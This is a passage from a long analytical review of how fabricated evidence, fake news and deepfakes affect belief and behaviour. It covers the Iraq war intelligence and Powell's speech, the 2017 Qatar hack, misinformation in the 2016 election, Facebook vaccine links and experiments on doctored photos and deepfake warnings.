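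Accounts differ on how far the administration bent the intelligence. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, but three of its Democratic members wrote that public statements and repeated requests for revision amounted to pressure. Prados thinks the agencies censored themselves. Either way, the administration seems to have settled on removing Saddam Hussein before most of the analysis was written.

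The US government's response to the exposure also suggests that the uranium claim was not its reason for going to war. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Security Council that the Niger documents were not authentic and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Cheney replied on television that the agency was wrong, and the invasion began on 19 March.

The forgeries may still have won votes in Congress. But the House authorised force by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23, so 28 senators would have had to change sides to defeat the authorisation, compared with three in 1991. Congress was also relying on the whole estimate, including a claim about aluminium tubes that came from analysts' error and not from forged evidence.

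### Powell's speech and support for the invasion

Powell spoke to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, and American networks carried the speech live. Gallup (2003) asked people just before the speech, just after it and ten days later whether they favoured invading Iraq with ground troops.

| Gallup poll | In favour of invading | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 November 2001 | 74% | September 11 attacks |
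| 2–4 September 2002 | 58% | Cheney's speech on Iraq's weapons |
| 23–25 January 2003 | 52% | |
| 31 January–2 February | 58% | Bush's State of the Union address |
| 7–9 February | 63% | Powell's speech |
| 17–19 February | 59% | Worldwide protests against the war |

Each figure has a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls is about 4. The rise of 5 points after the speech is just outside that margin, and the later fall of 4 is just inside it. If everyone had heard about the speech, the rise would imply a persuasion rate of about 12% among the 42% who did not already favour invading. By mid-February the gain had shrunk to one point, a rate of about 2%. Curveball's trucks were only one part of the speech, so their effect was presumably smaller.

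People's beliefs moved more than their support for war. *Public Rallying Around Bush's Call for War* (Moore 2003, for Gallup) found that the share of Americans who were certain that Iraq had facilities for making weapons of mass destruction rose from 46% to 55% in a week, and the share certain that it had biological or chemical weapons rose from 50% to 56%. Many of these people probably already wanted an invasion or opposed it for other reasons, such as the lack of UN approval. The Pew Research Center's *Powell Reversed the Trend but not the Tenor of Public Opinion* compared several organisations' polls and found gains in most of them, but the same reservations as before about allies and the aftermath.

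Most Americans supported using force against Saddam Hussein years before the Niger papers reached anyone in Washington. *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War* (Smeltz, 2023) reports that seven in ten told Gallup in February 1998 they would support an attack on Iraq, and that a year later 74% supported using force to remove him.

Gershkoff and Kushner, in *Shaping Public Opinion*, argue that official rhetoric did far more than weapons to build support for the Iraq war. They found that 12 of 13 speeches Bush gave between September 2002 and May 2003 mentioned Iraq and terrorism in the same paragraph. Bush never said that Saddam Hussein had ordered the September 11 attacks, but listeners could easily infer a link. Gershkoff and Kushner also cite a poll in which 82% of Americans would have supported the war whether or not anyone found banned weapons.

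They have a point about the weapons, though the 82% is probably too high. A note in their article gives an average of 64% across four polls on this question. Even at that figure, false evidence about weapons cannot have been essential to most people's support.

Gershkoff and Kushner's evidence that the rhetoric persuaded people is weaker. In one poll, 10% of respondents said that Powell's speech had converted them to supporting the war. Unless others had moved the other way, that would have raised support by 10 points, twice the rise Gallup found. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and some who credited the speech had probably leaned towards war already. Gershkoff and Kushner also show that Americans who followed the news about Iraq closely were more likely to support the invasion, but these people may have differed from the rest to begin with.

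In a poll that interviewed the same people twice, the share who thought there was enough evidence of a link between Saddam Hussein and the terrorist group al-Qaeda rose from 38% to 68% after Powell's speech. Gallup found that the share certain of such a link stayed at 39%. The questions differ, and many people could have come to find the evidence sufficient without becoming certain. Pew also judged the al-Qaeda link the least persuasive part of the speech, so the 30-point rise should not carry much weight on its own.

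Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. In Gallup's series, support for an invasion was 74% in November 2001, before Bush had made a public case against Iraq. It stayed between 52% and 59% from September 2002 until Powell's speech, while the speeches were linking Iraq to terrorism. The rhetoric may have stopped support from falling further, but it did not visibly raise it. Support jumped by about 9 points in March 2003, as the war approached, but Gershkoff and Kushner themselves attribute that to a rally around the flag.

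### The planted quotations in Qatar, 2017

On 24 May 2017 the website of Qatar's state news agency published remarks attributed to the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, praising Iran and the Palestinian group Hamas. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates regard Iran as a dangerous rival. Qatar announced that hackers had planted the quotations, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and trade ties with Qatar, and Saudi Arabia closed Qatar's only land border.

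The hackers posted false quotes attributed to the emir on the official site of Qatar's news agency, so they did not need to forge a document well. Readers who trusted the agency to report what the emir said had no reason to doubt the page until Qatar disowned it.

In July *The Washington Post* cited anonymous American intelligence officials who had concluded that the Emirates arranged the hack, but could not tell whether the Emirates had carried it out directly or paid someone else to do it. NPR (2017) reported that Anwar Gargash, the Emirati minister of state for foreign affairs, called the story "completely untrue". A month earlier CNN had reported that American investigators suspected Russian hackers. Both reports could be right if the Emirates had hired Russians, but neither came with published evidence.

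If the *Post* was right, the Emirati government knew the quotations were false, so believing them cannot have been its reason for acting. The other three governments might have believed them at first, but they had twelve days to consider Qatar's denial and could easily have cleared up a mistake about what the emir had said with a telephone call.

The four governments had already accused Qatar of backing radical Islamist groups, and in 2014 Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors for eight months over much the same complaints. In late June, the four governments issued 13 demands, which included closing the television network Al Jazeera, shutting a Turkish military base and reducing ties with Iran. None of the demands concerned the emir's supposed remarks. The Emirates' ambassador in Washington denied the hack but said Qatar's behaviour was real, and listed its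 support for extremists.

The quotations were therefore much more likely a pretext than a cause. They may have affected the date of the break and helped the four governments justify its suddenness to their citizens, who had been hearing for years that the Gulf monarchies were partners. There is little polling to show whether this persuaded them. The four governments restored relations in January 2021, although Al Jazeera was still broadcasting and the Turkish base was still open.

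## The alarm over online fake news and what was measured, 2016 to 2024

In July 2016 a website called WTOE 5 News reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump for president. Another page described the site as "a fantasy news website", but the article carried no warning, and Facebook users shared it more than a million times. Stories like this are fabricated evidence presented as journalism. Some of the people who wrote them wanted Trump to win, but most of the writers whom reporters identified wanted advertising money. Teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles earned tens of thousands of dollars from invented stories, some of which favoured Trump's opponent, Hillary Clinton.

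After Trump won, several commentators argued that he would have lost without fake news. In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) list the facts behind this view. Most American adults got some news on social media, and the most popular fake stories had spread more widely on Facebook than the most popular real ones. Many people who saw these stories said they believed them, and the most discussed fake stories tended to favour Trump.

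Britain had a similar argument about its June 2016 vote to leave the European Union. People worried about Russian social media accounts and about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had acquired the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Leave won by 3.8 percentage points, a much wider margin than Trump's in the states that decided his election. In 2020 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported that the government had not looked for evidence of Russian interference in the referendum. The most detailed measurements concern the American election.

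### How many fake stories people saw

Allcott and Gentzkow collected 156 election stories that fact-checkers had judged false. Facebook users shared the 115 pro-Trump stories 30 million times and the 41 pro-Clinton stories 7.6 million times. If each share led to 20 visits, the top of the range in earlier reports, people opened the stories about 760 million times, or about three times per American adult.

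Allcott and Gentzkow also surveyed 1,200 Americans after the election. On average, about 15% remembered seeing each of 14 major fake headlines, but about 14% remembered headlines that the researchers had made up for the survey and that had never circulated. Most of the reported memories were therefore mistaken, and only the small gap between the two figures reflects real exposure. Applying that gap to all 156 fake stories on their list gives an average of 1.14 stories seen and remembered per adult. The true figure could be higher, because the list was incomplete and people may absorb a headline without remembering it.

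Earlier research had found that one more television advertisement moves vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake story was as persuasive as an advertisement, fake news moved the vote by a few hundredths of a point. Allcott and Gentzkow take no position on whether it decided the election, but their figures show roughly how persuasive the stories would have had to be to do so.

Clinton would have won if she had also carried Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Trump's largest margin in those states was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin, so for fake news to have decided the election, about 0.39% of voters there would have had to switch to him because of it. About four in five shares were of pro-Trump stories, so the average adult remembered roughly 0.7 more pro-Trump stories than pro-Clinton ones. Each extra story would have had to win over about 1 in 175 of the people who remembered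 it. That is nearly 30 times the effect of a television advertisement, and it matches Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic figure for campaign contact close to a general election. If people remembered three stories each, 1 in 460 would have been enough.

Fake news could have decided the 2016 election only if it worked much better than ordinary campaigning. One reason it might have, according to Allcott and Gentzkow, is that a story such as a papal endorsement of Trump is far more surprising than a typical advertisement, so it should have a larger effect on anyone who believes it. But the people most likely to believe such stories already tended to favor the candidate the stories helped. Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely to believe a pro-Trump headline than a pro-Clinton one, and Democrats showed the opposite tendency, by about 17 points. This tendency was about ten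 points weaker among people who made up their minds in the last three months of the campaign, the voters a fake story was most likely to sway.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. Much of what they posted was opinion, so the main fabrication was the accounts' identities. Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen the agency's content over two years.

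Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tested whether the agency's posts changed anyone's mind. About 1,500 American Twitter users answered a survey in April 2016 and again just before that year's presidential election, and the polling firm YouGov later recorded how they had voted. The researchers also collected the posts that had appeared in each person's feed, whether or not the person read them.

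One percent of these users received 70% of the posts from Russian accounts, and 10% received 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user received about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues estimate that exposure to the Russian accounts changed support for Trump by −0.18 points (90% confidence interval −1.15 to 0.78), so the best guess is a tiny shift towards Clinton. They also measured nine political attitudes, and how far apart people thought the candidates were on each. For 17 of the 18 measures, they ruled out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to above 58% of it.

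The top of the interval for votes, 0.78 points, applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. Across the whole electorate, it comes to about 0.16 points. Even if all of those voters had switched from Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates would have changed by only about 0.33 points, less than half of Trump's margin of about 0.78 points in Wisconsin.

The study's main weakness is that the 1% of the sample who received most of the Russian posts were only 15 people. The estimates depend heavily on them, and the effect on very heavy users in general remains uncertain. The study is also not an experiment, and it covers only Twitter posts. It leaves out the genuine Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked in 2016, which American news media reported on for weeks.

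Eady and colleagues add that a foreign campaign can succeed through the reaction it provokes in the target country. Some Clinton supporters came to attribute the 2016 result to Russia, much as Labour supporters had blamed the Zinoviev letter for their party's defeat.

### Is the harm overstated?

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that journalists and politicians exaggerate how much false material people see because they cite view counts without the total number of views. A deceptively edited video of Joe Biden drew more than 17 million views in 2020. By comparison, the 20 most popular Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 drew 776 million views, which was only 0.04% of all views on the site. The Russian content that might have reached 126 million people was 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds.

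Studies of several kinds of material have found the same pattern as Eady and colleagues did.

| Material | Amount | Heaviest users |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy websites, around the 2016 US election | 5.9% of visits to news sites | The fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits |
| Links to untrustworthy sites on Twitter, 2016 campaign | 6.7% of political links | 1% of users saw 80% |
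| Russian accounts on Twitter, 2016 campaign | 4 posts a day in the last month, against 141 from news media and politicians | 1% of users received 70% |

Fake news websites received between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021, but Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Budak and colleagues think counts of shares partly explain this gap. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data. The comparison that caused so much alarm in 2016, between the most popular fake and real stories, relied on such counts.

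A small share of someone's reading can still matter. The Zinoviev letter was a tiny part of what British voters read in 1924, but its word count is a poor measure of its importance. Share of reading is a better guide to the influence of ordinary partisan messages, which compete with thousands of others, than to that of a single surprising claim that everyone discusses.

According to PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*, Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi also argue that the public debate mistakes the cause, because they see misinformation as largely a symptom of deeper problems such as distrust of institutions. On this view, people who already distrust doctors or the other party look for stories that justify their distrust, and would find another justification if those stories disappeared.

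### The case for taking it seriously

Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, reply that misinformation can be both a symptom and a cause. A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but we still blame the person who lit the match. If misinformation were only a symptom, removing all of it would change nothing, which they find implausible. This rebuts the claim that misinformation is only a symptom, but it does not show how much removing it would change.

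Critics object to counting only websites that publish invented stories. Respected outlets also mislead by reporting accurate facts selectively. A false story can spread as a general impression among people who never saw the original, and repetition makes a claim seem truer. An organised campaign that repeats one story in many places may therefore have more effect than the same number of unrelated falsehoods. *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that, under a reasonably inclusive definition, misinformation is common enough to matter and has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviour.

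*Misinformation is a symptom*, a commentary on that article, accepts that false stories shape specific beliefs, such as that vaccines cause autism, but denies that this shows the stories cause people to refuse vaccines. As in the dispute over pretexts for war, the disagreement is about what people would have done without the false story.

A few believers can do serious harm even when average exposure is low. In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India, and BuzzFeed News reported at least 16 lynchings in which mobs killed 29 people. One video that circulated was a Pakistani child-safety film with its explanatory ending cut off. A survey of Indian voters would probably have found that the rumours had no effect on their politics. Budak and colleagues agree that the danger is greatest among small groups of heavy consumers, and probably in countries outside the United States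 and Western Europe, where platforms moderate less and researchers have much less data.

The clearest case of a large, fast change in opinion came after the 2020 American election. The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Rory Truex found that the share of Republicans who considered the result legitimate fell from nearly 75% on election day to about 40% within days, as Trump claimed that Democrats had stolen it. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because supporters of a losing candidate usually trust the result less. But the claim came from a sitting president whom these voters trusted, and television broadcast it widely. Trump's lawyers did not show the best-known supposed proof, genuine security footage of ballot counting in Atlanta, until December. Most of the fall had already happened by then, so the footage gave believers a reason for something they already thought.

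Tay and colleagues also suggest that false stories can make people dislike the other party even when they recognise the stories as false. The evidence for this is mixed. Budak and colleagues cite an experiment in which Americans who stopped using Facebook became no less hostile towards the other party, although their views on policy moved closer together.

### The Facebook vaccine study

Both sides of the dispute can cite a 2024 study in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts (also one of Budak's co-authors) and David Rand. It estimated how much links on Facebook discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19 in the first three months of 2021. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method.

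The researchers first showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured whether they became less willing to be vaccinated. A separate group rated the same headlines. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. Using such ratings and language-processing software, the researchers then predicted the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links. Finally they multiplied each link's predicted effect by its number of views:

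$$\text{effect per user} = \sum_i \frac{v_i}{N} \times p_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the number of views of link $i$, $N$ is the number of American Facebook users, about 233 million, and $p_i$ is the predicted change in vaccination intentions from one view.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 8.7 million views, or 0.037 per user, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. In the experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points. Multiplying views per user by this effect gives a drop of about 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05.

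Vaccine-sceptical links that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered intentions to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much as flagged links did. They were less persuasive per view, but far more people saw them. The most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* article whose headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination and that federal health officials were looking into the cause. The headline was accurate, and the article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but many people would have seen only the headline. The article had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined, and would have had about twice their total effect even if each view lowered intentions by only 0.5 points.

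Outright fakes reached few people, as Budak and colleagues argue, but Tay and colleagues rightly point out that counting only those fakes misses most of the harm. People could be misled without a forgery, as they were by old photographs shared again with new captions.

The study's 46-fold ratio is more certain than its 2.28-point estimate. The estimate adds up the effect of every view as if none faded, although the effects of campaign advertising fade quickly. It also assumes that someone scrolling past a headline reacts like a survey participant who has just read it. These problems distort the ratio less because they affect both kinds of link. The study's estimate that up to 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical content is exploratory, and depends on people acting on what they tell a survey. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs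 on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which a single true or false item did not significantly change willingness to be vaccinated, but an effect of one or two points would be easy to miss without thousands of participants.

The flagged links may also have had so few views partly because Facebook limited their spread. If so, the small effect of outright fakes in 2021 does not show how large their effect would be on a platform that did not limit them.

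### From belief to behaviour

In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 review for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues conclude that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. This supports the idea that effects shrink at each step from belief to action, though few studies measure behaviour directly. Several of these researchers had argued against playing down misinformation, so their finding of small effects on intentions is hard to attribute to bias.

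But a few fabrications can do great damage even when the average effect is small. In 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield that suggested a link between the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journalist Brian Deer later showed that Wakefield had misreported the medical histories of the 12 children in the study. British newspapers and broadcasters covered the claim for years, and the share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. The paper may not have caused all of that fall, but van der Linden and colleagues cite a study from Italy that compared different groups over time and found that news coverage of the same false link reduced childhood vaccination there. Unlike the websites in Veles, Wakefield's paper had the backing of a respected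 journal and years of national news coverage.

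## Experiments on fabricated images and video, 2002 to 2026

Most experiments on fabricated pictures and video are survey experiments, so they measure belief better than votes. Unlike in studies of online news, researchers can make the fake and control who sees it.

### Doctored photographs and memory

*A picture is worth a thousand lies* (Wade, Garry and colleagues, 2002) tested whether a doctored photograph could make adults remember an event that never happened. Relatives of 20 participants supplied childhood photographs and confirmed that the participants had never been in a hot-air balloon. The researchers pasted each participant's childhood image into a balloon basket and mixed the doctored photograph with genuine ones. Over three interviews, they asked participants to recall each event and try to picture it. By the end, 10 of the 20 reported at least some memory of the balloon ride.

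Every participant saw the fake photograph, so the picturing exercise may have produced some of the false memories on its own. With only 20 participants, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, rather than the 50% observed. But when Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the experiment (*Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*), nearly half of their participants also claimed to remember the event.

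Garry and Wade (2005), in *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words*, showed some people the fake balloon photograph and gave others a short false description of the ride. The description produced more false memories than the photograph.

Doctored photographs can also change what people believe about public events. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, showed Italians either original or altered pictures of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest in Beijing and a 2003 protest in Rome. The altered Rome picture added riot police and a masked demonstrator to a peaceful march. People who saw it recalled more violence, damage and injuries than people who saw the original, and were less inclined to join future protests. The study had 299 participants, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007).

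Nash (2018), in *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs*, showed people pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay and the 2011 royal wedding in Britain that had been doctored to add protesters and unrest. Some viewers saw a version with a written disclaimer or one so badly edited that it was obviously fake, and even these versions could shift people's beliefs about the events. Nash suggests that a picture helps people imagine a scene, which later feels familiar after they have forgotten why.

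### Video against text and audio

In 2019 Chesney and Citron warned that almost anyone would soon be able to make a convincing false recording, and that such recordings could distort elections and cause panic. Communication researchers had theorized that people trust video more than text because video looks more like the real world, which made the warning plausible.

Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) tested this theory on genuine political videos. They randomly assigned about 7,600 Americans to watch clips from a set of 72, read transcripts of them or see neither. People who watched the clips were more likely than those who read the transcripts to believe that the events had happened. The two groups differed much less in their attitudes and intentions, and no more than transcript readers differed from people who saw neither. Because the clips were real, the experiment could not show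 whether people detect fakes.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) used a well-known deepfake that BuzzFeed published in 2018, in which Barack Obama seems to call Donald Trump a "dipshit" until a split screen shows that the comedian Jordan Peele is providing the voice. They randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch a 4-second clip of the insult, a 26-second clip that led up to it, or the full video, then asked them whether Obama had ever called Trump that.

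Only 15% of those who saw the shortest clip said yes, compared with 17% of those who saw the full video and its explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The two deceptive clips left more people unsure, with 35% and 37% answering "I don't know" compared with 28% for the full video. The 17% who said yes after the full video had seen the hoax explained, so many of them were probably guessing that Obama had said something similar in private, which the word "ever" in the question allowed.

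Vaccari and Chadwick also found that uncertain viewers had less trust in news on social media, and they concluded that deepfakes may damage trust by spreading doubt. But their estimates imply that average trust was only about 0.01 points lower, on a four-point scale, among people who saw a deceptive clip. They had no group that saw an unrelated video, so they could not measure the effect of seeing the deepfake compared with not seeing it.

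Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) compare formats most directly in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. In autumn 2020 they showed mock Facebook feeds to a nationally representative sample of Americans. Some feeds included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio recording, a text or a performance by an impersonator. Other feeds included an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing about a scandal.

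Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that, in a sample of 5,724 people, the video deceived 42% of its viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video also made people like Warren less, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the other formats or the attack advertisement.

Video can help people catch a fake. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (2022), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues asked 501 people to judge 32 speeches by Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. Participants were right 57% of the time with only a transcript, compared with 50% for guessing, 81% with sound, and 86% with sound and picture. A strange voice or an unnatural mouth gives viewers clues that a transcript lacks. But participants knew that half the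 speeches were fake and were looking for mistakes, so people scrolling through a feed would probably do worse.

Experiments on other subjects have mostly found similar results. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) gave 982 Americans false claims about the missing airliner MH370 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The claims came as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with a real video from another context. Only the real video about Ukraine made the claims more credible than text alone.

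### Damage without belief

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fabricated material that linked an innocent politician to a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos worsened people's attitudes and emotions towards the politician and made them less willing to vote for him or her, but text-only fakes did not. Videos made with ordinary editing did as much harm as deepfakes.

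Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) found in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* that a deepfake can lower a politician's ratings even if viewers doubt it. In a 2021 experiment, they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. Some Americans saw a genuine speech, while others saw a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had attacked the Capitol that January. The Dutch deepfake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

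In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches but still rated Pelosi and Buma lower after watching them. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician, while those who already disliked Pelosi or Buma hardly changed their ratings. Watching the video twice lowered Pelosi's ratings further but did not make it more believable. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. The deepfake did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot.

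In another experiment, with 1,187 people in the same two countries, an implausible deepfake of a Democratic politician was less credible than a plausible one but hurt the politician more. A plausible fake shows a politician saying something close to what voters expect, so even people who believe it have little reason to change their opinion.

In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) measured how credible people found a video separately from what they believed was true. They showed each of 802 Austrians one of four posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Each post contained an authentic video, the same video with a misleading caption, a crudely edited version or a deepfake. Viewers rated the edited version and the deepfake low on credibility, but both led them to believe the false claim. The deepfake also lowered their opinion of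 von der Leyen.

An Irish experiment suggests that such effects vary a lot between targets. Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing deepfakes possible with public tools. They showed each of 443 people one fabricated story about either Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, or the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that 6% of those who read the story as text said they remembered the event, compared with 14% for the audio and video versions and 25% for a video made with a paid service.

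The deepfakes cut people's willingness to vote for Harris by 31% when they heard only audio and by 23% when they saw the paid video. The McDonald deepfakes had no effect on voting intentions. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the 443 participants were divided among so many versions. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports that, in Murphy's view, earlier results on false memories did not indicate a "uniquely powerful threat".

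### Warnings and fact-checks

Labelling a fake may not remove its harm if it can do harm even when people doubt it. The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on labels, requiring people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how seeing a label before watching a deepfake affects viewers.

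The researchers filmed an actor as a fictional local official, John Carter, who admits in a bar that he took a bribe. They then made a deepfake by replacing the actor's face with another man's. A control group watched the real film with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. In the main experiment, 275 Americans saw one of these videos. Some first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that someone had identified this video as a deepfake. The table gives the share who judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

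| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Real confession | 90% | 82% | 66% |

The share was 10% in the control group. Each figure in the table comes from 34 to 40 people, so the mid-range percentages could be wrong by about 16 points in either direction. But two other experiments had similar results. In one, 53% of 75 people judged Carter guilty from a deepfake after a specific warning. In the other, 223 British participants saw a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat, and the warning lowered the share who believed the fake confession from 88% to 56%.

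Clark and Lewandowsky stress that even people who accepted the warning still relied on the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that it was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 52 include viewers who answered "maybe yes", and someone who thinks a confession might be real has a reason to suspect the man shown making it.

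The fictional setting is a bigger problem. Participants knew almost nothing about Carter except what the video showed, and some may have called Carter guilty as they would a character in a novel. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. People first read a page about a hit-and-run accident, including statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician. A control group read only that page, while the others also watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who claimed to have seen the politician at the wheel. A warning that the content was likely to be false made people less inclined to think the politician guilty, but those who were warned still suspected him more than the control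 group did.

In the second experiment, a voice introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The bad reputation and a warning together cut the deepfake's effect by only about half, compared with the respected doctor and no warning. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike leaving an event unexplained. Nobody offered participants another suspect, so the deepfake could still supply an explanation after the accusation was withdrawn. Heuer described a similar habit among intelligence analysts, who keep a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited.

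The evidence on fact-checks is mixed. Dan found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm from the fake scandal videos and in some cases removed it. In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, a point-by-point correction made people doubt the videos even more but did not restore the politicians' ratings. The results may differ because a correction can only undo the harm that comes from believing a fake, and few people who watched the Pelosi or Buma video had believed it. Nobody has tested this explanation with both kinds of fake in one experiment.

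### Why the results conflict

Researchers compared deepfakes with different things, which explains much of the conflict between their results. Barari and colleagues also found that a deepfake hurts its target, but a text about the same scandal did about as much harm. The Pelosi and Buma experiment compared the deepfake with a genuine speech, so it cannot show whether a written report of the same remarks would have worked as well. The genuine speech may also have widened the gap between the groups by making people like the politician more.

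Dan's results are harder to reconcile with those of Barari and colleagues, because Dan did include text. Dan also varied the scandal, so one unusual story is less likely to explain the result, whereas Barari and colleagues tested a single politician who had just run for president. However, Wittenberg and colleagues used 72 clips, far more than anyone else, and found that video increased belief somewhat more than text did but had little extra effect on attitudes. Their result is the best guide to the average message, although pictures may matter more in a secretly filmed scandal than in an advertisement.

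The quality of a fake affects whether people believe it. Groh and colleagues found that people spotted 83% of deepfakes that used a voice actor but only 72% of those with a cloned voice. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports an experiment that used a professionally made deepfake of Tom Cruise. Researchers told people that at least one of five clips was fake and asked them to pick it out. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, reports that 21.6% succeeded. Picking one clip at random would have worked 20% of the time.

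Quality is also the main reason to expect the older figures on belief to be too low today. Barari and colleagues collected their answers in 2020, and the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes date from 2021 and had visible glitches. Even the newest deepfake in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments dates from 2024. But quality explains the damage to reputations less well. Dan found no difference between crude edits and deepfakes, and viewers of the Pelosi video liked her less even though they noticed something was wrong.

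Another reason for small average effects is that people cannot lower a rating that is already at the bottom. Suppose half of a sample rates a politician 1 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the other half gives a 5. If a fake lowers the supporters' ratings by one point, the average drops by only half a point. This fits the Pelosi result, and it would make any fake about a divisive politician look weaker than the same fake about someone little known. The drop among supporters also matters for elections, because theirs are the votes the politician could lose.

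Researchers also asked participants different questions. Vaccari and Chadwick asked whether an event had happened, while Dan asked how they felt about a politician and whether they would vote for that politician. Hameleers and colleagues asked about both and found that feelings changed more than beliefs.

It can be rational to dislike Pelosi a little more after watching a doubtful video. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that she really said those words has some reason to lower her rating, just as the viewer in the bribery example had some reason to suspect the minister. Only a viewer who is certain the video is fake has no reason to lower her rating. Experiments so far have not cleanly separated people who rate a politician lower even when they are sure the video is fake from people who are merely sceptical.

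### Doubt about real video

In two survey experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned some people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to call a video fake, even when it was real, and did not make them better at telling fake videos from real ones.

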